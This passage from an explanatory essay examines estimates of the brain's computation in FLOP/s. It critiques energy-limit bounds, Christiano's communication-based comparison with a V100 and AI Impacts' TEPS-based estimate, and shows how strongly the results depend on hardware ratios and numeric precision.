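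This problem is especially clear in a more recent estimate. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, calculate that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times Landauer's minimum power. They propose that small groups of neurons store information as repeating patterns of electrical activity, and estimate that the whole brain can hold 7.48×10^18 bytes, or 6×10^19 bits. They then assume that the brain works through this entire memory every 50 milliseconds, and that each operation handles three 64-bit numbers (two inputs and an output):

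(6×10^19 bits) ÷ (3 × 64 bits × 0.05 s) ≈ 6.2×10^18 FLOP/s

If every operation erases 128 bits, the minimum power is:

(6.24×10^18 per second) × (128 bits) × (2.97×10^-21 J) ≈ 2.37 W

Ma and Guo compare this with 3 watts, their figure for computing and communication, which gives the factor of 1.26. Against the brain's full 20 watts, the factor would be 8.4.

The result depends almost entirely on the memory estimate. Ma and Guo assume 86 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, so their estimate of 6×10^19 bits is about 140,000 bits per synapse. Although a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, the estimate assumes that neurons can distinguish moments separated by the Planck time, 5.4×10^-44 seconds, which Ma and Guo describe as the physical limit. It also assumes that groups of neurons nest inside larger groups in a way that multiplies the number of possible patterns.

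Ma and Guo's own conservative estimate of the memory, which leaves out the nesting but keeps the Planck time, is 8.24×10^15 bytes, about 900 times smaller. With that estimate, the same formulas give a minimum power of 2.6 milliwatts, and the brain uses more than 1,000 times that. The closeness of 2.37 watts to 3 watts shows only that Ma and Guo's assumed number of operations would not break the energy limit, although they treat it as support for their theory.

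### Mistaking the ceiling for an estimate

A number below the ceiling is physically possible, but not necessarily likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) blur this distinction in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* when they write that Carlsmith's four methods "converge" on 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s of computation occurring in the brain. The methods did not converge, and required FLOP/s does not measure activity in the brain. Carlsmith gave 10^21 as a level that is probably more than enough, so treating it as the top of a range of estimates makes high figures look better supported than they are.

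Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They start from 10^15 to 10^16 and multiply by about 1,000, because biological neurons are more complex than artificial ones, and by about 100, because neurons compute whether to fire even when they don't fire. These are substantive arguments about neurons and should be judged on their merits. They also note that the result is within the upper end of Carlsmith's range, but this adds little support when the upper end comes from a ceiling, since an estimate can be far too high and still fall below a ceiling.

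The energy figures count against their estimate. At 10^21 FLOP/s, a 20-watt brain would have about one-fifth of an ATP molecule to do the work of each FLOP, whereas Christiano was willing to bet on at least 10. At 10^20 FLOP/s, it would have about two molecules.

Their forecast depends heavily on which figure they use. At their assumed price for Nvidia's H100 chips, running a human-level AI that needs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million per hour. They allowed for wide uncertainty about how much computation such an AI would need, and gave a 16% chance that the cost would fall below $25 per hour by 2043, assuming the necessary algorithms exist. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the same chips would cost $2.50 per hour.

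## Estimating computation from the brain's communication

The communication method relies on the fact that a computer's arithmetic units sit idle if information reaches them too slowly. Carlsmith's argument has two premises. The first gives the brain's communication bandwidth, the amount of information it can send per second over various distances. The second is that, given this bandwidth, a certain number of FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain.

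No physical law connects how much a machine communicates to how much it computes. A machine could perform a billion operations on each byte it receives, or none. The second premise therefore depends on the balance between communication and computation that well-designed machines tend to have, and the result is a best guess that could be too high or too low.

The communication method is attractive because communication may be easier to measure than computation. Spikes seem to carry most of the brain's long-distance communication, and their information content is fairly easy to estimate. Counting operations is harder because nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations. *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes this case and estimates that communication takes at least 10% of the brain's energy. Paul Christiano argued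 that it would be strange for the brain to devote so many resources to axons if it had a better channel, so he expected chemical messengers and non-neuronal cells to carry less information. The method breaks down over very short distances because communication and computation become hard to distinguish, since even a multiplication consists largely of moving bits around.

### Comparing the brain with a V100

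Christiano's estimate, recorded in Open Philanthropy's notes, starts with the timing of spikes. Suppose a neuron fires about once per second, with a precision of one millisecond. Each spike can then fall into any of 1,000 time slots, so its timing carries:

log2(1,000) ≈ 10 bits

This figure is not very sensitive to the assumed timing precision. If timing mattered down to the microsecond, a spike would carry 20 bits, only twice the original 10. The firing rate matters more. A neuron that fires once every ten seconds sends about 13 bits per spike, but only 1.3 bits per second.

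About 10^8 axons cross the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the brain's two halves. At 10 bits per second each, they carry about 1.25×10^8 bytes per second. Christiano thought these axons made up a significant fraction of total axon length, and put a likely bound of 10^9 bytes per second on communication across the brain. For shorter connections, which let each neuron reach about 10 million others nearby, his bound was 10^11 bytes per second, close to what 100 billion neurons would send at 10 bits per second each.

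A V100 exchanges about 3×10^11 bytes per second with other chips and 10^12 with its own memory. These rates are about 300 times the brain's long-distance communication and 10 times its short-distance communication. Since the V100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, Christiano's comparison suggests that 10^14 FLOP/s or less is enough to match the brain.

This step assumes that if you know only that two machines are comparable on one dimension, your median guess should be that they are comparable on the others too. Carlsmith compares this to judging two cooks. If Bob's cheesecake crusts are about as good as Maria's, the best guess is that his fillings are too, because the crusts are evidence of his general skill. That guess should change once you have tasted something else they made.

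Brains and chips can also be compared on other quantities, such as memory. Carlsmith cites a 2015 study by Bartol and colleagues that found at least 4.7 bits of information at each synapse. At about one byte each, the brain's synapses would fill the memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, so comparing memory raises the estimate by the same factor. The table gives the estimates if computation scales in strict proportion to each quantity.

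| Quantity compared | V100 | Brain | Implied FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication | 3×10^11 bytes/s | 10^9 bytes/s | 3×10^11 |
| Power | 300 W | 20 W | 7×10^12 |
| Short-distance communication | 10^12 bytes/s | 10^11 bytes/s | 10^13 |
| Memory | 3×10^10 bytes | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 |

Assuming that computation and memory scale in strict proportion to communication is cruder than Christiano's argument, which proposes only a median guess, but the table still tests his assumption. Communication alone would suggest that the brain has no more memory than a V100, though it appears to have thousands of times more. If the guess is that far off for memory, there is little reason to trust it for computation.

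Christiano partly allowed for memory. The 10 million neurons within reach of a short connection have roughly 10^10 to 10^11 synapses, about as many as a V100 has bytes of memory, so he was comparing access to similar amounts of stored information. However, the short-distance bandwidth of 10^11 bytes per second is a total for the whole brain, while one V100 could store the synapses of only one such group of neurons. A cluster large enough to store every synapse would have at least 30,000 times that bandwidth.

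### Counting spikes at synapses

AI Impacts measures communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit used by a supercomputer benchmark called Graph500. The computer receives a large random graph, which is a set of points (vertices) joined by links (edges). It starts from one vertex and visits all its neighbours, then all of theirs, until it can reach no more. According to *Performance Analysis of HPC applications on the Aurora Supercomputer* (2025), the graph has 16 times as many edges as vertices, the test uses 64 randomly chosen starting vertices, and the score is the number of edges in the connected part of the graph divided by the time taken.

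A brain can't run this test, but it is itself a network. AI Impacts treats neurons as vertices and synapses as edges, and counts a traversal whenever a spike arrives at a synapse:

(1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS

When *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace 2015) summarised this estimate, the Sequoia supercomputer held the record at 2.3×10^13 TEPS. The estimate put the brain somewhere between equal to Sequoia and about thirty times better.

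The conversion from TEPS to FLOP/s is based on eight supercomputers. In AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, their median ratio was 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP/s per TEPS, and the mean implies about 590. Applying the median to the brain gives about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains have a similar ratio.

The TEPS figure relies on several assumptions. It leaves out communication inside neurons, which could make it too low. It treats one traversed edge as equivalent to one spike, although a spike's timing may carry more information. One of the people behind the estimate expected this to change the figure by less than a factor of two. It also uses the average firing rate of neurons as the average rate at which spikes arrive at synapses. If the neurons that fire most often have the most synapses, the true rate is higher.

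A neuron also has far more links than a vertex in the Graph500 benchmark. AI Impacts estimates 3,600 to 6,400 per neuron, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses, compared with an average of 32 per vertex. AI Impacts expected this to make little difference, since search time depends mainly on the total number of links. The brain's local connections should make its network easier to traverse than a random one.

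A machine's TEPS score depends heavily on the size of the graph. NVIDIA took first place on the November 2025 list with 4.1×10^14 TEPS, using 8,192 H100 chips on a graph of 2.2 trillion vertices and 35 trillion edges. That is about 50 billion TEPS per chip. On a graph about 33,000 times smaller, a single node of a Chinese machine reached 1,845 billion TEPS on 83 watts, according to Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025). Ten such nodes, each searching its own small graph, would match the low end of the brain's range. Large graphs are slower largely because processors have to exchange messages. The brain's equivalent in TEPS therefore depends on how much of its traffic stays local.

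### Why the two estimates disagree

The TEPS estimate is at least 100 times higher than Christiano's 10^14, mainly because AI Impacts counts a spike at every synapse it reaches, while Christiano counts the information in it once, as it travels along the axon. If the brain has 100 billion neurons, AI Impacts' synapse count implies that a spike reaches 1,800 to 3,200 synapses on average.

The hardware ratios widen the gap between the two estimates. A V100 performs about 100 FLOPs for each byte it exchanges with its memory, so Christiano's 10 bits per spike correspond to about 125 FLOPs. The TEPS estimate uses 530 FLOPs per traversed edge, and a spike reaches about 2,000 synapses, which gives about a million FLOPs per spike.

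Either way of counting can be reasonable. The copies of a spike contain no new information, so a computer that stores many of the receiving neurons on one chip could send that chip a single message. But the computer would still have to look up the strength of each synapse. Adam Marblestone, another Open Philanthropy adviser, pointed out that the brain stores long-term memory in the same place it computes. A synapse's strength is already where the spike arrives, whereas a V100 usually has to fetch such numbers from memory.

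If each arrival required fetching one byte, the brain's memory traffic would be 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 bytes per second, well above what one V100 can handle. At 100 FLOPs per byte, this gives about 2×10^15 to 6×10^16 FLOP/s. Changing only what counts as communication therefore moves Christiano's estimate most of the way to AI Impacts' estimate.

### How much the answer depends on the hardware

Both estimates use a ratio taken from particular machines, and other machines have very different ratios. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer reached about 2.04×10^14 TEPS in 2025, according to RIKEN's *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025). Its speed on Linpack, the standard arithmetic benchmark, is 4.42×10^17 FLOP/s in the TOP500 supercomputer ranking. Its ratio is therefore about 2,200 FLOP/s per TEPS, four times the ratio AI Impacts used. With an earlier Graph500 result for the same computer, 1.39×10^14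 TEPS, the ratio would be about 3,200. A faster graph search on the same computer can therefore lower the ratio, and with it the estimate for the brain, by about a third.

Number precision has a larger effect. As R&D World explains, TOP500 ranks computers by arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, while chips can work much faster on shorter, less precise ones. The Chip Letter's *GPU Compute* estimates that 550,000 H100s provide 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s at 64 bits (about 2.5×10^13 per chip), or 4×10^20 in 32-bit tensor arithmetic (about 7.3×10^14 per chip), which uses circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. For NVIDIA's record cluster, switching from the 64-bit figure to the 32-bit tensor figure raises the ratio from about 510 to 14,500 FLOP/s per TEPS.

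A computer's speed also depends on the type of arithmetic task. Linpack keeps a machine's arithmetic units busy, while the HPCG benchmark solves equations that require much more data movement per operation. LineShine in Shenzhen, which TOP500 (2026) still ranked first in November, reaches 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack. According to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), it reaches 2.2×10^16 FLOP/s on HPCG, or 1% of its Linpack speed. Fugaku's HPCG speed is 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s.

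| Source of the ratio | FLOP/s per TEPS | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Fugaku, HPCG | 78 | 1.4×10^15 to 5×10^16 |
| 8,192 H100s, 64-bit | 510 | 9×10^15 to 3.3×10^17 |
| Eight supercomputers (AI Impacts) | 530 | 9×10^15 to 3.4×10^17 |
| Fugaku, Linpack | 2,200 | 4×10^16 to 1.4×10^18 |
| 8,192 H100s, 32-bit tensor | 14,500 | 2.6×10^17 to 9×10^18 |

The H100 cluster's 64-bit ratio is almost identical to the one AI Impacts found a decade earlier, but this is weak evidence of a stable relationship because Fugaku's ratio is four times higher. Searching a graph uses hardly any floating point arithmetic, so an engineer could double a computer's arithmetic units without changing its TEPS score, and this would double the estimate for the brain.

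Christiano's comparison has the same weakness. The V100's 10^14 FLOP/s is for 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 also communicates more than the brain does, so the same reasoning would give 7×10^14 FLOP/s or less for the same brain. Scaling in proportion to bandwidth avoids this problem, but the result still depends on precision. Depending on the version, an H100 exchanges about 2×10^12 to 3.4×10^12 bytes per second with its memory. The brain's 10^11 bytes per second would then correspond to 2×10^13 to 4×10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit tensor arithmetic, but only about 10^12 at 64 bits.

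The comparison based on memory also gives a high figure on newer hardware. LineShine's LX2 processor performs 6×10^13 FLOP/s at 64 bits and has 32 gigabytes of fast memory in its package, according to *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026). This is about as much memory as a V100 has, so storing one byte per synapse in fast memory would again take 3,000 to 30,000 chips. That many LX2 chips would perform about 2×10^17 to 2×10^18 FLOP/s.

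### Finding the right balance

The best ratio of computation to communication depends on the task, so better measurements would not settle which ratio to use. Multiplying large matrices reuses each number many times, while searching a graph does little computation on each piece of data before fetching the next. No single benchmark represents the many different things the brain does.

Computers and brains also developed under different constraints. Christiano noted that traditional processors did less computation per unit of communication than the graphics chips now used for AI, partly because software is easier to write when a program can access anything in memory. Applying the traditional processors' ratio to the brain would give a very low estimate of its computation. The brain didn't have to be easy to program, but it had to be made of living cells, fit inside a skull and run on energy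 from food.

Christiano's proposed remedy is a production function, a formula relating a system's performance to the resources it devotes to communication and computation. He suggested starting by assuming roughly logarithmic returns, so that each doubling of either resource adds about the same benefit. An even split is then a sensible default, because moving from 50/50 to 75/25 increases one resource by half but halves the other, which usually reduces performance overall.

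Such a function could test claims about the brain. Suppose someone claims that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s with Christiano's short-distance bandwidth of 10^11 bytes per second. That is a billion FLOPs per byte, ten million times the V100's ratio. Unless neurons need extremely few resources to compute, evolution would have produced a better brain by shifting some of those resources to communication. Even if neurons do need so few, a computer might match the brain's performance with fewer FLOP/s by communicating faster, since extra computation improves performance less when communication is the bottleneck.

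But an even split of resources gives a number of FLOP/s only if we also know how much useful computation the brain gets from each joule, which is close to the original question. It is also unclear whether the brain splits its resources evenly. In Levy and Calvert's energy audit, long-distance communication in the cortex uses 35 times as much power as computation. Christiano himself cautioned that an accurate model would be much messier, because communication and computation are not really two separate budgets.

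Carlsmith had not vetted either estimate and gave them little weight, though he thought the approach might be useful with more work. He suggested first measuring the brain's bandwidth at different distances. Researchers could then study how engineers trade communication against computation in different tasks, and how far those trade-offs apply to brains.
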